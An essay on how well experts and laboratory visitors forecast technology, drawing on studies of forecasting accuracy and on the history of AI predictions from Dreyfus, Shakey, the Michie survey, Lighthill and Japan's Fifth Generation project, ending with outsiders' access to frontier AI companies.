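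## Whom to ask, and how much weight the answers deserve

The third premise of expert scanning is that informants report accurately on the state of a technology and its prospects. Engineers should be able to do this even if they know little about how society will receive their work. The evidence is mixed, and two reviews of old predictions reach nearly opposite conclusions.

Wise, a historian, compared predictions that Americans made between 1890 and 1940 with what had happened by the 1970s. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the specific subject, so experts were not much better guides than non-experts. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more accurate than predictions of change, so listening only to cautious people would not have helped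 either.

Luu reached almost the reverse conclusion about computing. After his futurists had all scored badly, he turned to people who knew software deeply. One was Steve Yegge, the programmer who earned 4.5 out of 9 and who worked at Amazon and later Google. Yegge's predictions were mostly about the next five to ten years. He had read a lot, noticed which subjects people were mentioning more often, and written down what he thought would follow. He expected moderate changes rather than the revolutions the futurists predicted. His big miss was predicting that programming languages based on Lisp would take over.

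Luu's other example is a set of internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, made public through the legal case against the company. Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other executives expected the web browser to become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and to matter more than any operating system. They also foresaw how Microsoft might fail to control the internet, and it later failed in that way. The memos contain no dated predictions, so Luu could not score them as he had scored the futurists. He judged their general picture about as accurate as Yegge's, and more impressive because it was more ambitious.

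Both reviews cover expert forecasting in general, not what a visitor learns by questioning experts. They are still relevant because a visitor depends on whatever foresight his informants have.

### When knowing more helps

The largest study of expert forecasters comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, on questions such as whether inflation would rise or war would break out in Korea. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. They argue that knowledge stops improving forecasts beyond roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good news magazine. If that were true of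 technology, a forecaster would not need to visit laboratories.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the choice of questions had made the experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005) he complained of "severe selection bias", because Tetlock had left out questions that experts would consider dumb. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (2007) he added that experts excel on exactly those questions, and that Tetlock had helped the random guesser by sorting the possible answers into sensible categories. Tetlock had also tested a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts and worse than chance. Caplan's point is a good one, but a forecaster deciding whom to interview will be choosing between a specialist and a well-read generalist, not an undergraduate, and Tetlock found little difference between specialists and such generalists.

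Tetlock later found that specialists did beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. His 2023 paper with Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

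They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. For nuclear weapons, this is roughly the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a country that later declared itself a nuclear power than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Tetlock and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that the specialists' AUC fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at twenty-five, while the generalists' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Specialists gave India, which did test and declare its weapons, an average chance of 75%, compared with the generalists' 54%. They also raised fewer false alarms, giving Taiwan a 1% chance, compared with the generalists' 7%.

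These results come with large caveats. Tetlock and colleagues admit that their samples were small, their definition of expertise was crude, and their schedule left forecasters little time to think. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of becoming a nuclear power in the period, but it did not.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation, which Tetlock and colleagues find convincing, is that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular, but not so regular that everybody can see them. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check them one by one. Borders change for too many local reasons for a specialist to do the same.

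### Horizon, subject or selection

How far ahead the forecasters looked may not fully explain the difference between Wise's result and Luu's. Fye and colleagues found much lower accuracy beyond ten years, and Yegge mostly stayed within that limit, so he had an easier task than someone writing about 2100. But Luu notes that futurists were also well below 50% accuracy on their short-range predictions. Tetlock's specialists struggled to beat outsiders on questions about the next one to five years, but had a clear advantage on questions about nuclear weapons twenty-five years ahead. A longer horizon makes forecasting harder for most people, but it doesn't determine whether experts will do better than others.

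The subject of the predictions probably explains more. Luu points out that many predictions about computing ask whether a trend will continue, which seems easier than foreseeing an event like the Arab Spring. Everyone could see that computers were getting faster, but mainly specialists knew what was making them faster and what might stop it. This fits Treisman's description of a subject in which expertise helps. Wise's collection also included predictions about the effects of technology, where an engineer has no obvious advantage. If engineers were better at predicting the technology but no better at predicting its effects, an average over both could hide much of their skill.

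Selection also accounts for much of the difference. Luu took his futurists from somebody else's list but chose Yegge and the Microsoft executives because he remembered them being right. Anybody chosen that way will have a good record. Luu acknowledges the problem but replies that Yegge stayed accurate after Luu first noticed him, often for the reasons Yegge had given. That is a fair defence of Yegge, but nine predictions are very few. Even if they were a random sample of his predictions, 4.5 correct would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 77%.

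The defence works less well for Microsoft. Luu contrasts its executives with those of Novell, IBM, AT&T and Sun, whose vision of the future he considers less effective, but those companies were also full of people who understood computing. Luu's examples and Wise's averages can both be right if some experts forecast very well and many others poorly. In that case, a forecaster gains little from interviewing experts unless he can identify the good forecasters among them.

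How experts think offers some guide to how much weight their answers deserve. Gardner and Tetlock divide experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything and are very sure of themselves, and foxes, who use many ideas and often say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than chance, and the foxes did modestly better. Hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however" when explaining their forecasts. Luu found the same fault in the futurists he reviewed, who tended to explain everything by Moore's law or quantum mechanics. He says he had written nearly all of his review before he read Tetlock's work, which makes the agreement more persuasive. The finding is awkward for interviewers because hedgehogs give clearer answers and better quotations.

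Another sign is how informants treat their own mistakes. Yegge thought readers of Luu's review had been too generous to him, and Microsoft's executives criticized themselves in writing for not foreseeing that a lack of backward compatibility would doom major products such as OS/2. A visitor can ask an informant what he expected ten years ago and where he was wrong. In the interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock names serious overconfidence as the major finding, so an expert who remembers no mistakes deserves some suspicion.

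A visitor who asks for probabilities can also check whether they fit together. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual chance, which becomes 63.4% over a century. By the same formula, an engineer who gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving in the next five years should give it about 67% over twenty-five, if the chance stays the same in each five-year period. He might still sensibly say 30% for twenty-five years, for example if he thinks the present approach will either work soon or fail. But he should be able to explain his answer, and the explanation may be more useful than either number.

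### An interview that would have helped

Ray Kurzweil's forecasts about computer chips show how talking to the right person can help. Kurzweil expected computing performance to grow faster than exponentially. According to Luu, Kurzweil's curve combined points from the silicon era with one much older point, which helped bend the curve upwards.

Semiconductor engineers had specific reasons to doubt that curve. Chip companies had been beating the industry's official roadmap, but by means that the engineers did not expect to last. For decades, smaller transistors had also used proportionately less power, a relationship known as Dennard scaling, so designers could raise a chip's speed without overheating it. That was about to end. Signals would also soon be delayed more by the wires between transistors than by the transistors themselves. Even if companies kept shrinking transistors, chip speeds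 would therefore no longer rise as they had. Processor clock speeds did stall in the mid-2000s.

If Luu remembers the period correctly, a chip designer could have told Kurzweil that the mechanism behind his curve was failing, but not what computers would be like in 2022. Luu thinks a reasonable forecast made in 2000 would have put a lot of weight on much slower progress and some on several ways fast progress might continue. An outsider would have needed to do painstaking work to arrive at that forecast.

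Trends may predict timing better than opinion does, but according to New Space Economy's second-hand account, experts often identified events that later occurred. Kurzweil's mistake suggests using both, taking a date from the trend and asking the engineer what would have to remain true for the trend to hold.

### Access without foresight

Luu joined Google in 2013 and found that trends hard to see from outside were fairly obvious within the company. He writes that Google's internal data should have made the importance of mobile phones clear by 2010, yet in 2016 and 2017 some start-ups were still building websites that hardly worked on a phone.

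Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on a lot of data, was another example. In 2012 quite a few people at Google independently wanted the company to bet heavily on it, and a billion-dollar investment in specialised hardware seemed clearly worthwhile. But Luu also describes an unnamed competitor that had the same information and missed the opportunity for years, because, he says, it didn't understand how to make deep learning research practical. A visitor to that company could have spoken to well-informed people and come away with the wrong forecast.

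The case rests on Luu's recollection, and the opinions he describes date from the year before he arrived. Successful bets are easy to remember, and people at Google who wanted to spend a billion dollars on something else probably no longer bring it up. Luu considers and rejects hindsight as an explanation, at least for mobile phones, but nobody outside the company can check.

Microsoft provides a better-documented contrast. In 2007, Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor as chief executive, said, "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share." Luu observes that Ballmer and his colleagues had information as good as Microsoft's leaders had a decade earlier, yet many of their predictions were no better than the futurists'. Access can hardly explain the difference. One possible reason is that the earlier memos were private advice on what Microsoft should do, whereas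 Ballmer was speaking in public about a rival to the phones that ran Microsoft's software. He may have believed what he said, but an interviewer would have heard his public position.

### Four distortions

Even informants who know their field well can mislead a visitor. They may want to promote their work, or their laboratory may not be typical. The visitor may also misunderstand what they say, or hear many people repeat the same opinion.

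People outside business also have reasons to promote their work. Tetlock and colleagues note that experts have career incentives to exaggerate the value of what their profession knows, and they expected specialists in nuclear weapons to overestimate the risk of the weapons spreading. But for countries that stayed non-nuclear, those specialists mostly gave lower probabilities of acquiring the weapons than generalists did, so career incentives don't always lead to exaggeration. Still, an engineer whose funding depends on a project is a poor judge of when it will succeed.

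One way around this is to ask about the past. Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on artificial intelligence at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, began doing so in 2012. He asked researchers with about twenty years' experience in a field of AI what share of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up (Hanson 2012, *AI Progress Estimate*). Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that his field, solving constraint satisfaction problems, had passed human ability twenty years earlier.

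An informant has lived through the period in question, and a sceptical visitor can compare his answer with papers from the time. Hanson usefully asked about each field as people understood it twenty years before, because researchers could otherwise draw its boundaries in hindsight around whatever had gone well.

The question is much less useful for setting a date. A field that covered 5% of the distance in twenty years would need another 380 at the same pace, and Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. But the pace can change, and nobody can measure the distance. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied another eighty years for natural language. Within ten years, chatbots could converse fluently about almost anything. That may not cover all of human ability with language, but it is much more progress than her figure implied. A visitor should therefore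 treat the answers as a description of the field so far and ask separately what has recently changed.

The results of Hanson's question also depend heavily on who answers it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied the same arithmetic to his roughly fifteen answers and to 107 from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

| Respondents | Median implied wait from 2020 |
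|---|---|
| Hanson's informants | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 years |

Only eight people in the survey had twenty years' experience, so the figure of 142 is very uncertain, but the pattern is clear. AI Impacts suggests two possible explanations: most progress may have come recently, which would lower the average rate that veterans remember, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. Either way, a visitor who interviews only eminent professors will reach a different forecast from one who interviews their students.

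The same goes for laboratories. *Expert Opinion*, a chapter from a forecasting textbook on the O'Reilly website, warns that the way a forecaster selects experts influences which experts he ends up with. He can reduce this effect by listing the competing approaches before the first visit, then visiting at least one laboratory that works on each. People who have left the field are also worth interviewing, since they have less reason to defend it. If the groups disagree, he should report their answers separately, because an average of 24 years and 142 years would match neither group's answer.

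A visitor who doesn't understand the field will learn little from even good informants. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, Hanson recalls reading about dramatic AI demonstrations in 1983, when he was a 25-year-old physics student. He concluded that machines must be close to outthinking people, left his studies and went to Silicon Valley. After nine years of AI research, he realized he had been quite wrong, and he says such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. Knowing this history protects a visitor from getting overexcited, but a visitor who discounts every demonstration will also discount any that turns out to be important.

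Preparation is the more reliable protection. Luu retells a story by the programmer Joel Spolsky, whose software specification Bill Gates reviewed at Microsoft. Gates had received the document only about a day earlier, yet he had written notes on every page. His questions grew harder until he asked whether anyone was really looking into the details, such as whether the date functions in two programs would work the same way. Spolsky could answer, and knew that they differed for January and February 1900. With questions like these, a visitor can find where an informant stops knowing and starts guessing. Luu rightly adds that writing notes in the margins isn't enough to produce understanding. A visitor who lacks the background for such questions needs to bring a specialist, as the JTEC panels did, or send an account of the visit back to the laboratory for correction.

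### What eight yeses are worth

Interviewees who work in the same field read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often believe the same things, so they may share mistakes that combining their answers won't remove. Tetlock and colleagues explain that averaging improves a forecast when people have roughly the same information but make random mistakes with it, because those mistakes cancel out. When people know different things, more elaborate ways of combining their answers do better.

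A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a visitor uses past cases to estimate that a technology has a 20% chance of reaching general use within fifteen years. He then asks ten informants whether it will, and eight say yes. He knows from experience that such people say yes 80% of the time when a technology does reach general use in the period asked about, and 60% of the time when it does not.

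It is easiest to work in odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The visitor starts with odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3, and each no multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2. If the informants formed their views independently, the new odds are

0.25 × (4/3)⁸ × (1/2)² ≈ 0.62,

which is a probability of about 38%. Eight out of ten sounds like a strong endorsement, but these informants are so enthusiastic that six out of ten would be expected to say yes even if the technology were going to fail.

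If all ten say yes only because they are repeating one opinion common in the field, their answers count as a single yes. The odds rise to 0.25 × 4/3, or 0.33, and the probability rises to 25%, compared with 82% for ten independent yeses.

| What the visitor hears | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ten independent answers, all yes | 82% |
| Ten independent answers, eight yes | 38% |
| Ten independent answers, seven yes | 19% |
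| Ten independent answers, six yes | 8% |
| Two laboratories, each with one shared view, both yes | 31% |
| Ten people repeating one shared yes | 25% |

In the last case, interviewing more members of the same group adds nothing. Visiting a second, independent laboratory raises the probability to 31% if it agrees and lowers it to 14% if it doesn't. A visitor can tell which case applies by questioning people separately and asking each one how he knows. If five of them mention the same experiment, their answers count as one piece of evidence, and the visitor should read the paper.

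A no from people like these deserves more attention than a yes because it is rarer. A single no would lower the probability from 20% to 11%, a larger change than a single yes would produce. Yet visitors tend to treat a lone dissenter as an eccentric.

The result also depends heavily on how often informants say yes to technologies that later fail. If that rate were 30% instead of 60%, eight independent yeses out of ten would raise the probability to 98%. A forecaster can't learn this rate from the interviews. He has to look up what people in the same field said about earlier projects, including forgotten ones, in sources such as old trade magazines and conference talks.

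## What visitors to AI laboratories foresaw between 1965 and 1993

Researchers, critics and reporters have published forecasts about artificial intelligence since the 1950s, so early forecasts are easy to find. Between 1965 and 1993, several observers studied much the same laboratories and reached opposite conclusions. One reported that a machine with average human intelligence might be three years away, while another thought no digital computer would ever reach that level. Some toured the laboratories and others mostly read about the work, so comparing their forecasts helps show how much the visits contributed.

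### A philosopher checks the claims

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, forecast that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. RAND later hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its work on AI. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued mainly from the researchers' own publications, so his method was closer to reviewing documents than to visiting laboratories.

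Dreyfus found the results much weaker than their reputation. In 1958 Simon and two colleagues described their chess program as not fully debugged but good in the opening. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could find the textbook replies to a master's moves into the middle game, and the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines could already play well. In October 1960 Simon's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. On Dreyfus's account, Wiener and Scriven were both repeating a myth that grew out of the claims for this one unfinished program, so interviewing them would have produced two eminent witnesses but not independent evidence.

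Dreyfus found similar disappointments in machine translation and print reading. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, and a leading researcher now called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation "grim". In 1957 one expert had promised that a machine would be able to read a whole printed page in about two years' time. In 1959 the best estimates were that a versatile print reader was five years away, and by 1963 none was in sight. Dreyfus described a pattern of early success on easy tasks followed by diminishing returns. He measured the failures only against the researchers' own expectations.

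These careful observations supported a modest forecast that Simon's deadlines would pass unmet. Dreyfus went much further and argued that people process information in ways that programs cannot. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece, because a vague awareness of the whole board draws his attention to it. People also pick out what is essential in a problem, and they tolerate ambiguity until the context resolves it. A digital computer needs every relevant fact spelled out, and in daily life the list of relevant facts is endless. A bet on a horse race, for example, may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod.

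Dreyfus used this to make a forecast for each kind of task. He expected progress in simple formal systems, such as checkers and some branches of logic, but only a little in chess and go. He thought no digital program could understand ordinary language or recognise varied, distorted patterns, and that real progress on these tasks would need an entirely different sort of computer. He wrote that "the boundary is near" but gave no year.

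Seymour Papert, a colleague of Marvin Minsky at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He mocked Dreyfus's claim that an arm controlled by a digital computer could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. A robot at Bell Labs was playing the game by the late 1980s. Papert also complained that Dreyfus treated his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. This is a sound objection to the claim of impossibility, but it gave no reason to expect a working algorithm soon, and those for language and vision took decades.

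Simon's forecasts about chess and mathematics came true about thirty years late. Minsky says in an interview recorded by Web of Stories that no machine became world chess champion until the 1990s. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra. Dreyfus was right about Simon's deadlines, but he underestimated how quickly chess programs would become competent. In 1965 he wrote that none could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 one from MIT beat him. The machine that beat the world champion in 1997 won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Dreyfus had called this "counting out" and thought it could not succeed without a human sense of the whole board.

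Dreyfus's own evidence included an early sign of what would later prove his forecast about pattern recognition wrong. Two experts in the field had complained that no program could invent the features it used to tell patterns apart, so a human had to supply them. Dreyfus mentioned a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and evaluated its own features, and he conceded that it had partly solved this problem. But he still dismissed mechanical recognition as rigid enumeration. Neural networks that learn their own features from examples now recognise faces and handwriting well, and they run on digital computers. Dreyfus observed the programs of his time accurately, but he wrongly inferred a limit on the computer from the limits of programs whose rules people had written by hand.

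### The robot in the corridor

Electronics (1967), a trade magazine, reported on several laboratories trying to build robots. It described the project at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) as a mobile research platform that combined available techniques in one system. At MIT, Minsky was working on what he liked to call a visually controlled manipulator. He and the few others in the field generally avoided the word "robot" because it suggested science fiction.

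Three years later, Life magazine sent a reporter to the same two places. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) describes how a scientist at SRI typed an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot, whose name its makers spelled Shakey, rolled down a corridor, looked into rooms until it found the platform, pushed a ramp against it, drove up and nudged the block off. While the robot stood still, Darrach thought its wheels were too small to climb the platform, and he got gooseflesh when he "realized" that it was thinking the same thing.

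Shakey was a real achievement, and Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, call it revolutionary that one machine could perceive its surroundings, plan how to reach a goal and carry out the plan. But Darrach got gooseflesh because he saw it reach a solution that a person might also have found, and concluded that the process behind it was like a person's. He then extrapolated far beyond what he had seen in the corridor. With the right devices and instructions, he wrote, Shakey could explore the moon for months without direction from Earth, and with "a few equations" more it could recognise a familiar face.

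A visitor who asked what happened when the floor was cluttered or the light changed would have heard discouraging answers at other laboratories. Nilsson (2010), a history of the field by one of Shakey's builders, describes a robot arm that MIT demonstrated in December 1970. It looked at a stack of blocks, took it apart and rebuilt it, but it depended on precise lighting and carefully made blocks. At Stanford University, an early arm that sorted blocks had to move out of the camera's view before the system could check its work.

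Darrach reported several limits. Shakey understood about 100 words of written English, and computers had trouble telling speech from noise. Papert told him that a machine needed a page of instructions to understand that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't eat it for lunch. These facts should have made Darrach doubt the most famous forecast in his article. He quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. In the quoted forecast, the machine would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself.

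Minsky later denied having said this, and the evidence is mixed. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as forecasting in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", a much longer time. But it also attributes to him a remark from the same period that within ten years computers wouldn't even keep people as pets. This resembles his remark in Darrach's article that if people are lucky, the machines might keep them as pets, so the tone was probably Minsky's, whether or not the dates were. Darrach's article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald", which is a reason to doubt its accuracy.

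The denial matters less because Darrach checked the forecast with other researchers. Many thought Minsky's timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. No machine came close by 1985, roughly the date that reply implied. Darrach also reported that MIT's chess program would probably beat the masters in four or five years, or by about 1975. Chess programs first reached master level in 1983 and began to beat grandmasters in the late 1980s, so this forecast was roughly ten years too early. Much of the blame therefore lies with Darrach's informants, or with his choice of them. He mentioned many computer scientists who thought talk of independent machines was "cybernetic hoopla", but he dismissed them as mostly engineers preoccupied with hardware.

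### Sixty-seven computer scientists

A 1972 poll suggests how unusual Darrach's informants were. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, published the results in *Nature* the next year. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Almost all expected human-level computing systems to take at least twenty years, and they split roughly evenly between twenty years, fifty years and more than fifty.

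The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this is longer than the median in almost all later surveys, which was mostly thirty to forty years. The poll seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so people who expected it to take thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. Even so, the field as a whole was much more cautious than its reputation suggests.

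If one in ten researchers expected human-level machines within fifteen years, three chosen at random would all say so only one time in a thousand, yet Darrach heard it often. Perhaps he visited the most hopeful laboratories, or perhaps researchers made bolder forecasts to a reporter from Life than they would have on an anonymous form. Either way, he learned what some prominent people were willing to tell him, and a short questionnaire would have shown him that their colleagues disagreed.

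The third of respondents who said twenty years were wrong, since no human-level system existed in 1992. The fifty-year answer was much better. Most researchers would not have called any system of 2022 fully human-level, but at the end of that year the public began to use chatbots that could write essays and computer programs on request. Still, the median respondent may not have foreseen how this would happen. With so few choices on the form, fifty years may have been a convenient way to say "eventually, but not soon".

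Asked about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, roughly half of those who replied thought it was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few overwhelming. Darrach had presented much the same worry, but relied mainly on the people who felt it most strongly.

Michie was well informed about what worked. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported that DENDRAL, a Stanford program, outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds. Another program answered NASA scientists' English questions about moon rocks, using a database with a fixed format. Both programs succeeded on narrow subjects, using extensive knowledge that people had given them.

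Michie inferred that knowledge of this kind was the only way to solve machine translation. His example was a pair of sentences about councilmen who refuse some women a demonstration permit. The word "they" means the councilmen if the reason is that "they feared violence", but the women if the reason is that "they advocated revolution". Michie argued that a program needs a network of knowledge that reaches into almost every part of social and political life to choose correctly.

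Michie was right about the difficulty, but translation improved by a route he did not foresee. From the 1990s onwards, researchers trained programs on large collections of translated text without first writing down the social and political knowledge. A defender could fairly reply that a modern language model has absorbed such knowledge in training. But a visitor who followed Michie's advice in 1973 would have spent the following decades watching people write rules.

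### Lighthill and the replies

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, asked James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion of AI. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. His survey, which the council published in 1973 together with researchers' comments, divided AI into three parts. The first was advanced automation, such as reading print or guiding machines. The second used computers to study the brain. The third, which included building robots, was supposed to connect the other two, and it was the part he thought had failed.

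Lighthill's main reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that looks ahead in chess, or plans a robot's actions, has to consider every combination of steps. With ten choices at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 versions and a ten-step plan has ten billion. Methods that worked on toy problems would therefore fail on real ones. Lighthill expected neighbouring subjects to absorb the two useful parts over the next 25 years, and he regarded the general-purpose robot as a mirage.

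Researchers objected that Lighthill had described their main problem, the combinatorial explosion, as if they had not noticed it. In lectures in November 1972, Michie had called it the "natural enemy" of workers in AI and said that almost their entire craft consisted of fighting it. His remedy was stored knowledge. DENDRAL, for example, used what chemists know about stability to rule out most possible molecules before it examined any in detail. John McCarthy, who led Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that Lighthill had missed the point of the field, which was to study intelligent processes in their own right and not just to connect automation with brain research.

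Both replies were reasonable, but neither was a forecast. *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1973 memorandum among McCarthy's papers, is unusually frank about this. It holds that computers will "ultimately" manage any intellectual task people can do, faster and more reliably. It bases this confidence on the principle that intelligence is a mechanism and that a computer can carry out any mechanism people understand. It adds that the evidence had not changed appreciably in twenty years.

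If a researcher's confidence comes from a general principle, an impressive demonstration should not increase it. An interviewer who watches a robot and hears that the researchers are confident could easily mistake their confidence for a judgment about the robot. The principle also provides no basis for predicting dates.

The council cut its support for AI at most British universities after the report. British progress is therefore a poor test of Lighthill's forecast, because the forecast may have helped to slow it. But the United States kept spending more, and American robots in the 1970s still worked only in tidy rooms. Lighthill had assessed the state of the field accurately enough, but he was wrong to expect neighbouring fields to absorb it. The combinatorial explosion also proved a weaker barrier than he thought once programs could learn which possibilities to ignore.

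### Japan's Fifth Generation

DENDRAL's success convinced Edward Feigenbaum, one of its creators, that stored knowledge was the key to useful AI. He therefore took Japan very seriously when its trade ministry began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers designed to reason with such knowledge. The ministry called these computers the "fifth generation" because they would succeed machines based on valves, transistors and two generations of chips. It also planned for them to converse in ordinary language and translate automatically.

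In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck warned that these machines could give Japan the dominant position in computing during the 1990s. They thought even partial success might be enough, and they urged the United States to respond with its own national effort. The New York Review of Books quoted the book's complaint that most American intellectuals had not "the faintest idea what's happening", and noted that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. He stood to gain if readers believed him, though that does not make him insincere.

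Unlike Darrach's article, the book was about a machine that did not yet exist. In 1983 a visitor to the project's institute in Tokyo would have found a plan, a budget and a few dozen young researchers on loan from companies. The forecast therefore did not meet Kaku's later requirement that a prototype exist. It was based on Feigenbaum's experience with smaller knowledge-based programs and on Japan's recent record in cars and electronics. Those industries had improved products that already worked, whereas this project needed new discoveries.

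JTEC's 1987 study of advanced computing dealt almost exclusively with the Fifth Generation project, according to Gamota, while its 1990 study looked back on the project's successes and failures. A reader of both studies could have learned, two years before the project ended, that it was losing importance.

The panels' other findings fitted badly with the idea of Japanese dominance in computing. In a summary written near the end of the project, Gamota rated Japan strong in memory chips and laptop parts but weak in microprocessors, workstations, personal computers, and software research and products. He considered its machine translation products strong, but not for European languages. During the 1990s, American companies made fortunes in the areas where he had rated Japan weak. The visitors had recorded these weaknesses accurately, but their studies commonly extrapolated from Japan's strengths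 and forecast its growing dominance in high technology.

By its closing conference in 1992, the project had spent around $400 million and built several experimental parallel computers, the largest with hundreds of processors, along with an operating system and a programming language for them. It also had trial programs for subjects such as law and genetics. The ministry offered the software free, but few people wanted it. The machines could not converse or translate as originally planned, and ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that companies had little reason to buy special ones.

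Gamota acknowledged that many people considered the project a disappointment. He agreed that it had missed some of its goals and that some predictions had failed, but he argued that it had taught the Japanese many things they would need for the next phase of advanced computing. His claim is plausible as a judgment on training, but it is hard to test because he did not list the lessons. The ministry was already planning the next phase, and in March 1991 it had invited American and European companies and universities to join Real World Computing, another ten-year project that put more emphasis on neural networks.

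The book's forecast of what Japan would build failed mainly because of faulty inference, but the book was very effective as a warning. Partly in response to Japan, Britain began a large programme of computing research in 1983, which restored some of the funding AI had lost after Lighthill's report. The United States also increased its spending. Gamota's list of weaknesses suggests that the danger of Japanese dominance was smaller than it looked, though a few believers could argue that the British and American response prevented it.

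### How long the sceptics were right

Dreyfus and Lighthill beat the optimists on every date that fell before 1993. Over a longer period their record is much less good.

| Sceptical forecast | Roughly how long it held | What overturned it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess will yield only a little to programs (Dreyfus) | About 30 years at championship level | Very fast search, 1997 |
| Go will yield only a little to programs (Dreyfus) | About 50 years | Neural networks combined with search, 2016 |
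| Programs cannot recognise varied and distorted patterns (Dreyfus) | More than 40 years | Neural networks trained on large sets of images, from about 2012 |
| Programs cannot translate ordinary language in context (Dreyfus) | About 50 years | Learning from translated text, above all in the late 2010s |
| A general-purpose robot is a mirage (Lighthill) | More than 50 years | Nothing so far, though robots are improving |

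The dates are approximate because most of these forecasts didn't specify what would count as success. For example, machines that could read print in many typefaces were on sale by the late 1970s, long before programs could recognise a dog in a photograph.

In 1973, a forecaster looking ten or twenty years ahead would have done well to believe the sceptics, but for a forecast of 2020 it would have been better to believe the researchers about what was possible and ignore almost everything they said about how and when. No laboratory visit in this period could have settled the longer-term forecast, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more data and computing power than any laboratory had. Visitors could have seen early neural networks and programs that learned, but these performed poorly, and many leading researchers would have told them so.

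Robots have taken longest, and Michie gave a good reason to expect this. He observed that no human is an amateur at finding the way around a room or putting objects together by hand. Everyone is a grandmaster at these tasks after a lifetime of practice, so people mistake them for simple ones. Darrach made the reverse mistake when he wrote that pushing the block off the platform would tax a lively four-year-old. A four-year-old might need a moment to think of the ramp, but could easily cross a cluttered room to fetch it.

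## What an outsider can see inside today's AI companies

Darrach had to travel to SRI to watch Shakey push a block off a platform. Today anyone with a subscription can use AI models close to the best in existence, so visiting a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models) helps a forecaster only if he learns something its customers can't. Expert scanning assumes that he can get in and understand what he finds. In late 2026, an employee's access would probably put the forecaster two or three months ahead of a well-informed outsider. The companies give very few outsiders similar access, and they give it for safety checks, not for forecasting.

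### How far ahead the companies are

AI companies have sometimes kept important models to themselves for most of a year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, finished pretraining GPT-4 (the first and largest stage of training) about seven months before releasing it. Its o1 model, which reasons at length before answering, was secret for ten months, from at least November 2023 to September 2024. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck contrasts these cases with Mythos, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Anthropic published test results for Mythos one month after starting to use it internally, though the company had no plans to release the model at the time.

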